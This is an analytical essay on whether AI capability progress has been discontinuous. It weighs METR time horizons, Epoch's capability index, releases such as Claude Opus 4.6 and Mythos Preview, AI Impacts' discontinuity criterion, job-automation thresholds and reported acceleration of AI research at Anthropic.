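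### Money

Lewis thinks money is probably the least bad measure. The price people will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, in units everybody understands, though it doesn't show how much more capable the model is.

Many things besides capability affect economic measures. Firms take time to adopt a model, competition can push its price below its value, and a small advantage can win a whole market. By Lewis's account, METR's horizon rose from about one hour to five over 2025 and early 2026, while its studies of software engineers found effects on their productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Economic trends can also be as hard to extrapolate as any others. One reader noted that on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

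A task's price is not a reliable guide to its difficulty for AI either. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and METR reports that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. METR's Thomas Kwa would have expected price to correlate with the hours a job takes, and he still doesn't know why it didn't predict the models' success.

Researchers can also compare AI agents with people by what a given result costs. Cunningham (2026), in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, compares how well agents and people do as spending rises. On most tasks, agents' results level off sooner than people's, so beyond some level of spending it may be better to hire a person. In July 2026, METR proposed a related measure, the "expenditure horizon", and tried it on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces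 a new metric* describes the measure as a way to calculate when agents become more expensive than humans.

With this approach, researchers need only judge which of two results is better, and dollars supply the scale. But they still have to decide whether going from $1,000 to $2,000 is as big an advance as going from $100 to $200, or ten times as big.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Two Anthropic models show how much this kind of choice matters. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days (0.2 years) later. METR's figures for their time horizons, corrected in March 2026, are 293 and 719 minutes.

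Suppose first that horizons had been growing in a straight line since February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds, so the line starts near zero.

- Time from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5: 6.8 years
- Past progress: 293 ÷ 6.8 = 43 minutes a year
- Gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6: 719 − 293 = 426 minutes
- Years of past progress in that gain: 426 ÷ 43 = 9.9
- Years early: 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7

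On this reading, Opus 4.6 falls just short of being a discontinuity. Its gain of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 minutes gained from all earlier AI research. Lewis finds it absurd that a minor version update could advance AI more than everything from Alan Turing to Opus 4.5, and concludes that capability can't be linear in minutes.

Now suppose that the trend is exponential. The ratio of the two horizons is 719 ÷ 293 = 2.45, and log₂ 2.45 is about 1.295, so the horizon doubled about 1.3 times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published a week before Opus 4.6 came out, gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins:

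| Trend since | Doubling time | Normal time for 1.295 doublings | How early Opus 4.6 came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 254 days | 181 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 170 days | 97 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 115 days | 42 days |

So the same two numbers put Opus 4.6 almost ten years early on a straight line, or between six weeks and six months early on an exponential. The exponential clearly describes the horizon better. The straight line implies a horizon of nearly three hours for the best model of March 2023, but GPT-4, which came out that month, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. If we treat the horizon as a record in its own right, like the speed of an Atlantic crossing, Opus 4.6 was a small jump at most. But the exponential's good fit doesn't show that going from five hours to ten is the same improvement in general capability as going from five minutes to ten.

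Even the small jump may not be real. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 719 minutes to 431. The difference came almost entirely from four long machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, but takes the episode as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, so Opus 4.5's was probably still near 293 minutes. Going from 293 to 431 minutes is 0.56 doublings, which would take 73 days at the rate since 2023, and the two models were released 73 days apart.

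Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's estimated horizon can fall when the model does better on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve could drop more steeply, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length. METR's uncertainty ranges are also very wide. In January it put Opus 4.5's horizon between 170 and 729 minutes, a range that includes its later estimate for Opus 4.6. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks.

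### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about progress stay true however anyone stretches or squeezes the scale, as long as better models still get higher numbers.

| Statement | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| This model is more capable than that one | Yes |
| A rival took eight months to match it | Yes |
| This step was twice as big as the last one | No |
| Progress is speeding up | No |
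| This model came three years ahead of trend | Only if every plausible scale gives about the same answer |

The time a rival takes to catch up doesn't depend on the test's scale, because it is the gap between the dates on which two developers reached the same level. In the invented test at the start of this section, the best system reached 60 in January 2026. If a rival's system first reaches 60 in January 2028, the lag is two years, and it is still two years if the test is rescaled so that 60 becomes 4. "Years ahead of trend" also compares two dates, but one of them is a guess about when the old trend would have reached the new level. That guess requires extending a line beyond the data, and the date it gives depends on the scale, because a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

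One way to look for a jump without a unit is to measure how long rivals take to match the best model. If they usually catch up within six months, and one model goes unmatched for three years, it was probably far ahead on any scale. But this is only clear in hindsight. The lag also depends on how hard rivals are trying and how quickly they learn the leader's methods, so a large jump could produce a short lag if those methods leaked. And if every developer made the same jump at once, the lags would not be unusual.

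Changing the scale of a measure doesn't change how models rank, but switching to a different measure can. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports METR's first estimate for that model, the longest horizon METR had published at the time. At an 80% success rate, however, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes, behind the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so which model was ahead depended on how much reliability the user needed.

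Whether progress is speeding up depends even more directly on the scale. Exponential growth in the time horizon accelerates when measured in minutes but is steady when measured in doublings. A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the scale, because smoothly stretching a scale can't remove a sharp bend in a graph. The scale would need its own bend at the same level, perhaps where easy tasks give way to hard ones, which is what Lewis suspects happened in 2024.

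Very large jumps might also show up on every reasonable scale. Lewis notes that people can often compare big gaps without having units for them. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger than the first. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years early even on an exponential trend, and people could recognize an AI system that far ahead of its predecessors without a well-designed index. Smaller jumps like Opus 4.6 are harder to measure because the same jump can amount to ten years of progress on one scale and a few weeks on another.

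## Has AI's general capability jumped so far?

The best public measures suggest that general capability jumped once, when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and may have improved faster since. The jump equaled between nine months and two years of progress at the earlier rate. That is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, but AI now improves so fast that almost no advance could meet that standard.

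### The change of pace in 2024

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a similar index made only from maths tests
- an index made from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model has to write working code

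The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five allowed progress to speed up continuously. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged each curve on data it had not seen. They fitted each curve to the early models, compared its forecast with the next six months of results, then added another model and repeated the test. They also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions didn't change.

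The two separate lines gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which indicates both a jump and an acceleration. WeirdML showed neither. Several of the steepening curves also forecast well on individual measures, so the study can't establish an exact growth rate. The two-line version also had an advantage, because the researchers grouped the models after they knew the results.

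The three measures that sped up mostly test maths and programming. Software can check answers in these subjects, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards its successes. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Epoch AI later published index scores up to 1 September 2026. If we accept the index's scale, we can use AI Impacts' formula to estimate how many years early the reasoning models were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record before o1-mini, with a score of 130.0 in June 2024. GPT-4 had scored 126.2 in March 2023.

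- Past progress: 3.8 points ÷ 1.27 years = 3.0 points a year
- Gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini: 136.6 − 130.0 = 6.6 points
- Years of past progress in that gain: 6.6 ÷ 3.0 = 2.2
- Years early: 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0

Two years is the high end of the estimates. If the trend starts with GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI had put at 118.6 in an earlier version of the index, past progress looks faster and o1-mini was only about one year early. Epoch AI's fitted lines give an even lower figure. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

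On the first calculation, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to count as a discontinuity. No public model in Epoch AI's data scored that high until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

### Did AI speed up, or did the tests change?

Lewis, whose criticisms of the index are in the previous section, offers a rival explanation. Many new tests appeared in 2024, mostly of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis estimates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older tests. If the index's assumption about the shape of score curves is wrong, the index can't properly correct for this difference, and steady progress could look like a speed-up as models moved from the old tests to the new ones.

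METR's time horizon might have the same flaw as the index. About a quarter of its tasks are very short single steps, while most of the others take many steps. Errors compound across steps, so a small improvement in a model raises its scores much more on the long tasks than on the short ones. Lewis finds that METR's trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. If the time horizon does share the flaw, it doesn't independently confirm the index.

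WeirdML fits this explanation, since it is one test throughout and shows no bend. Epoch AI instead attributes the lack of a bend to WeirdML allowing only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training their models for. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a bend could easily have been missed, and the results don't settle the matter either way.

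Comparing models released at the same time is more informative, because sharper tests should affect all of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Sharper tests might exaggerate that gap, but they are unlikely to have created it. Anthropic's own version of the index also shows a gap between models with and without reasoning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, which is a model's error at predicting text before any reinforcement learning. Yet GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scored 142.5.

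Lewis also answers this, arguing that the new tests concentrate on what reasoning models do best, so the index has tilted towards them. This is a good reason to doubt that everything jumped. But reasoning models did get much better at maths and coding, so the objection is about how general the jump was, rather than whether there was one.

The case for a lasting acceleration is weaker, because models without reasoning sped up too. Their record score rose by 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 11 points a year to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI's single trend line for these models, at 6 points a year, doesn't show the change. Its earlier analysis also dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Sharper tests would explain why both kinds of model sped up, but so would heavier use of reinforcement learning on both. There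 are too few scores to tell which explanation is right, and most have margins of error of several points.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The next candidate for a jump was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It attracted attention mainly for its hacking abilities. Anthropic rates its models on a version of the index that, according to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, combines internal and external tests.

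Anthropic publishes a technical report, called a system card, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits a line to eight earlier Anthropic models. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months ahead of trend

Some accounts make the jump sound bigger. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes it as about six months of progress in two. Two of those months would have passed anyway, so this puts the model four months ahead. Mythos Preview's own system card compares the rate of progress before and after a chosen model, which gives a speed-up of 1.9 or 4.3 times depending on the model chosen:

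| Starting from | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Speed-up | Time until Mythos Preview | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 times | 4.4 months | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 times | 2 months | 6.6 |

The last column is the extra speed multiplied by the time it lasted. A speed-up of 4.3 times sounds dramatic because it is one large gain divided by a very short period. Measured in months, all these readings are fairly close.

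The jump nearly disappears on Epoch AI's scale. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, and thinks that is slightly too high because Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's trend line was at about 159.5 in early April, so a score of 161 would be only five or six weeks ahead of the trend.

Anthropic's line covers only its own models, which had been behind. Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four points below Epoch AI's trend line when it came out, so part of the leap was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. This is a better explanation than Todd's best guess, which is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch AI's depends more on maths. As a reader of Todd's post pointed out, the outside estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so different tests can't be the reason.

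Size may account for much of the rest. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so Todd thinks it was probably about five times as large. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the announcement, was only about one point, or less than a month, ahead of Anthropic's old trend line. This suggests that Anthropic had not suddenly become much better at making all its models, which is what we would expect if the jump came mainly from an unusually large training run. It doesn't show that the record returned to trend, because Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

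### The rest of 2026

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, half a point above the trend line. No model had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend line had risen to about 165. The data end before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't rule out a jump in the autumn.

In more recent work from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. The new figure falls between these estimates, so it is not clear evidence of a second acceleration, although the tasks have changed since January.

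The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that equals only about four months of progress at the current rate.

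METR's tasks are still mostly software tasks, so a steady trend on them may not mean steady progress elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

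There is some evidence of a second acceleration inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the central conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment drew on confidential information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

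Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of whether general capability has jumped. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5. Over roughly the same two periods, the best score from any developer rose by about 15 points a year and then 18, or less than 14 if we include the summer of 2026, when no one broke the record. So Anthropic's progress clearly sped up, but the field's as a whole hardly did, at least among released models.

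The trend in pretraining loss is different. It barely changed with the reasoning models of 2024, but *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds a very sharp bend in February 2026. The paper analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of a model's perplexity (a standard way to express loss) had been falling by about 0.022 a year, then began falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. By mid-November the faster rate would have produced a drop of about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. On this measure, OpenAI's models were therefore four or five years ahead of their earlier trend. No single model was responsible, so this was an acceleration rather than a discontinuity.

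Loss is a poor guide to general capability, however. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the latest, from November, is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in both capability and loss, so it might be the next jump.

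### Why a fast trend hardly ever scores ten years

On all these measures, AI is nowhere near a ten-year discontinuity in a single step. But when a trend is exponential, AI Impacts' formula becomes:

years early = number of doublings gained × doubling time − years since the previous record

The shorter a technology's doubling time, the more it has to improve to jump ahead by the same number of years. At 3.6 months per doubling, ten years is about 33 doublings, or a factor of ten billion. A jump that large would take a model's time horizon from 27 hours to about 150 million years of full-time work. On Epoch AI's index, ten years of progress at the current rate is 140 points, nearly four times the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

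The most famous leaps in the historical record would fail this test if they had happened on a trend as fast as AI's:

| Event | Size of the leap | Doublings | AI Impacts' score | Time for the same number of doublings at AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | about 4 times | 2 | 351 years | 7 months |
| First intercontinental missile | about 35 times | 5 | about 500 years | 1 year 6 months |
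| First nuclear weapons | about 2,250 times | 11 | about 7,000 years | 3 years 4 months |

Even a leap in AI as large as the one from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons would come less than four years ahead of the past trend. The lack of a discontinuity so far is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

Counting in years still makes sense for some purposes. If a developer expects a dangerous capability in 2028 and it arrives five months early, the developer loses five months of preparation, however fast the trend is. But ten years is too high a threshold for deciding that a jump matters, because a ten-year jump would be longer than METR's whole series of time horizons, which begins in 2019.

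One alternative is to count doublings, which measures the size of a step regardless of how fast progress was before it. The time horizon rose by about 1.3 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, or by 0.6 if we leave out METR's public tasks. Either figure is smaller than the jump from the first transatlantic flight, and far smaller than the jump from nuclear weapons. But we have no reason to think that doubling the length of task a model can complete is as big an achievement as doubling the speed of a crossing, and doublings are meaningless on Epoch AI's index because it has no true zero.

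Another test is whether a model falls outside the normal scatter around a trend. Epoch AI calculates a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. For models without reasoning, the range in September 2024 went up to about 137.7, and o1-mini was just inside it. By mid-December the range went up to 139.2, and o1 was well outside it at 142.7. Claude Fable 5 was well within the range for reasoning models. By this test, late 2024 was a real break, although Epoch AI calculated the ranges afterwards and from only 10 models without reasoning and 13 with it. The test also doesn't distinguish important breaks from trivial ones, since even a small step can fall outside the range if the earlier trend was very regular.

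The time rivals take to catch up depends least on the scale. These are the gaps in Epoch AI's data between a leading model and the first model from another developer to match its score:

| Model | Released | First rival to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 months |
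| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 months |

Some of these leads depend on small differences in score. Grok 4 missed o3's score by less than 0.2 points in July 2025, and if it had scored slightly higher, o3's lead would have lasted under three months. GPT-4's lead of nearly a year is by far the longest, which fits many people's impression that it was an unusually big step. The first reasoning models stood out more clearly from the trend, but another company matched o1-mini within five months. If Mythos Preview really would have scored 161, GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it after 16 days.

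## Could steady progress still bring a sudden change once AI covers whole jobs?

Even if general capability rises smoothly, its effects could arrive in one step. To do a job alone, a system needs every skill the job requires. AI's skills are uneven, so a system may be far better than people at most of a job for years while it can't do the rest. When it gains the last skill, an employer can suddenly use all the others too.

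AI Impacts' "uneven skills" argument is that steady progress could still bring a sudden change once AI covers a whole job. Its example is self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may detect bicycles much better than people do, so cycling might become much safer as soon as the cars are common. On this view generality is a threshold, because a system that covers a whole job is worth far more than one that covers nine-tenths of it.

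### A job of ten tasks

Suppose an analyst writes one report in a 40-hour week. The report involves ten tasks of four hours each, all of them necessary. An AI system learns one of the tasks every year, and does each task it has learned a hundred times as fast as the analyst. If k is the number of tasks it has learned, then:

output compared with the analyst alone = 1 ÷ ((10 − k) ÷ 10 + k ÷ 1,000)

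The first term in the brackets is the analyst's time and the second is the AI's. The formula assumes that the AI's work is as good as the analyst's, that passing work between them takes no time, that the analyst spends every hour saved on further reports, and that somebody wants those reports. The last column of the table shows what happens if the firm can't divide the job.

| Tasks the AI has learned | Reports a week if they share the job | Reports a week if one of them must do it all |
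|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

If the firm can't divide the job between AI and people, ten years of progress have no effect until the AI learns the last task. Dividing the job spreads out the gains, but the tenth task still multiplies output by about 11, while the ninth less than doubles it. At the average growth rate of the first nine years, output would have reached its tenth-year level almost nine years later. That jump is just short of a discontinuity, even though the AI learned its tasks at an even pace.

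The leap is so large because the analyst still spends four hours on every report until AI can do the last task. With those four hours left, even an infinitely fast AI could make the analyst only ten times as productive. If the AI did its tasks a thousand times as fast as a person, automating the last task would multiply output by about a hundred.

Other changes to the assumptions make the step smaller. If the AI learns the tenth task gradually, starting with the easy cases, output reaches 17 reports a week when the AI can do half of that task and 50 when it can do nine-tenths. If customers want only 20 reports a week, learning the tenth task only slightly more than doubles output.

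### Sharing the work, and where that fails

One of AI Impacts' two replies to the argument from uneven skills is that the effect should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, so AI Impacts concludes that the effect can't often be large. But it wrote this before finishing its historical search, which found a large discontinuity of this kind when planes gained the range to cross the Atlantic.

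More importantly, a new technology rarely has to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so self-driving cars won't bring a leap in navigation. Likewise, in most office work, a person can give one part to an AI and do the rest.

AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer is fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed. The same problem arises wherever a person has to follow the work as it happens. Suppose an AI takes one minute to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Together they get through about 5.5 decisions an hour. If the AI becomes six times as fast, that rises only to 5.9. Without the person, the slower AI would make 60 decisions an hour and the faster one 360. So the faster AI becomes while people still check its work, the more output will jump when they stop checking.

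An employer can often avoid this step by checking fewer decisions. With the faster AI, checking one decision in ten allows about 51 decisions an hour, and checking one in a hundred allows 225. Checking only a sample suits work such as small insurance claims, where a mistake costs little and doesn't affect the next claim, but not driving, because a person who watches the road for one second in ten can't take over in time. So a step is most likely in fast work where each action depends on the one before and mistakes are serious.

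### Thresholds in value

A related argument is that economic value could leap even if every technical measure rises smoothly. Boats might improve a little each year, for example, until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts calls such points "payoff thresholds". It replies, much as in Grace's economic argument, that people will spend nearly as much to cross a valuable threshold as crossing it is worth, so value for money should not jump even if a technical measure does.

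This works only if spending more is enough to cross the threshold. Developers may know exactly which skill their AI lacks but not how to add it. A developer also pays for a new skill only once and can then copy it. If several developers get the skill at about the same time, competition could push the price down towards the cost of running the system, and customers would receive much of the benefit at once.

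Revenue is a rough check on whether the value of AI has jumped yet. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the revenue grew. That looks like two fairly steady trends rather than the crossing of a threshold, though neither company has yet sold a system that can fill any job.

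AI Impacts also considers whether AI in particular might meet a payoff threshold because it competes with people. Human-level intelligence need not be special in nature, but people do most of the world's work, so a system that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could suddenly become very valuable. AI Impacts counters that people differ widely in skill, so AI overtakes them one at a time, and it overtakes even a single person on some tasks before others. There would be a threshold only under certain conditions, such as an employer having to hire either the person or the machine.

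That exception is the same case as the indivisible job. The reply that differences in people's skill make the change gradual also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI takes twenty years to go from matching the worst translators to matching the best, the profession changes gradually. If it takes six months, nearly all translators face competition from AI at almost the same time, even though their skills vary just as much.

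### Many copies, and the first of a new kind

A developer with one AI system that can do a whole job can run many copies of that system, so the total supply of skilled work might jump. AI Impacts replies that almost every product is cheap to reproduce after the first one, and that new software usually replaces something only slightly worse. Copying might amplify a jump already under way, but could hardly start one. In a variant of the argument, the enormous computing power needed to find a design for AGI is then available to run it. AI Impacts gives the same answer to this version, but is less sure that it has understood it.

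The reply works if the old system's output is as easy to increase as the new one's, but in the ten-task job it isn't. A thousand analysts who share their work with the nine-task system produce about 9,200 reports a week, and the firm can produce more only by hiring more analysts. With the ten-task system it needs only more computers, because the one added skill means output no longer depends on the number of people.

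*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. But running that many copies of an AI would take computing power, so the size of any immediate step would depend on how much was available when AI gained the last skill the work required.

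The argument that AGI would "start high" is about measures on which nothing has scored before. For example, the first plane didn't go very far or very fast, but it was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. AI Impacts replies that the examples it can think of are unimportant, like the width of a plane, and that an important new ability would also make some older, broader measure jump.

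Customers now pay for systems, such as language models, that can do parts of many jobs, so the first system to do a whole job will have useful predecessors. This weakens the argument that AGI might start at a high level of ability because partial versions would be useless, as half a word processor would be. AI Impacts adds that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people show that lesser general intelligences can work.

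### AI research is speeding up before AI can do all of it

AI research is a good occupation to check for a sudden change. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* predicts that automation will come most suddenly to software, less suddenly to chip technology, and least suddenly to chip production. One reason is that software work is entirely virtual.

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If the benefits came only once AI could do the whole job, Anthropic's progress should not have sped up yet.

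METR concluded in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

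The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check the 80% because the reasons for it are redacted. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so AI's share is less certain than the speed-up.

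These gains seem to have come in several steps. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace changed just once, with a step at Claude Mythos Preview, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The size of the speed-up was still a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

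Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of research. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The threshold matters for what Anthropic has promised to do, but research at 2.01 times the old pace is hardly different from research at 1.97 times.

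### What eight times as much code is worth

Code output at Anthropic has grown much faster than the company's rate of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer produced about eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". How much the extra code speeds up research depends on how severely the rest of the work limits progress.

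Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, instant coding would only double its pace, because researchers would spend all their time on the other work. They would also have no use for more than twice as much code. Since they are producing eight times as much, either extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work or much of it has little value.

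A common economic formula allows each kind of work to make up for the other to some extent:

research output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may take more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. If AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, useful code has only doubled and research output has risen by a factor of about 1.4. The number of lines rises eightfold in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by counting lines.

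Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result and reaches a much higher figure:

1. Capabilities depend on better methods as well as on training compute. If compute grows at the old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
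3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be around ten times.

Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, calls the last figure very uncertain. That figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. But METR warned in its review of the February risk report that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

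A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the 26% of work that AI does under light supervision. If AI did that 26% in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, they would be only 1.35 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, they would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before. That is possible if AI helps with nearly everything they do, but it is a demanding condition. (The calculation assumes that the 26% refers to the work researchers used to do, when some of it may be new.)

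Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. If those claims were true, faster researchers shouldn't have helped much, because computing power wasn't growing any faster. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could hold research back later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

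Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to be a bottleneck even if AI supplied abundant intellectual work, but thought progress might still be 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even if the feedback from better AI is too weak to keep progress accelerating. If that figure is relative to the pace before AI helped, Anthropic may already have much of the gain, and automating the last task would add little.

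### What people still do in AI research

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life", which might mean such contributions will come soon.

Models seem to fall short mainly in judgement, as they did when METR asked them to design new tests. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

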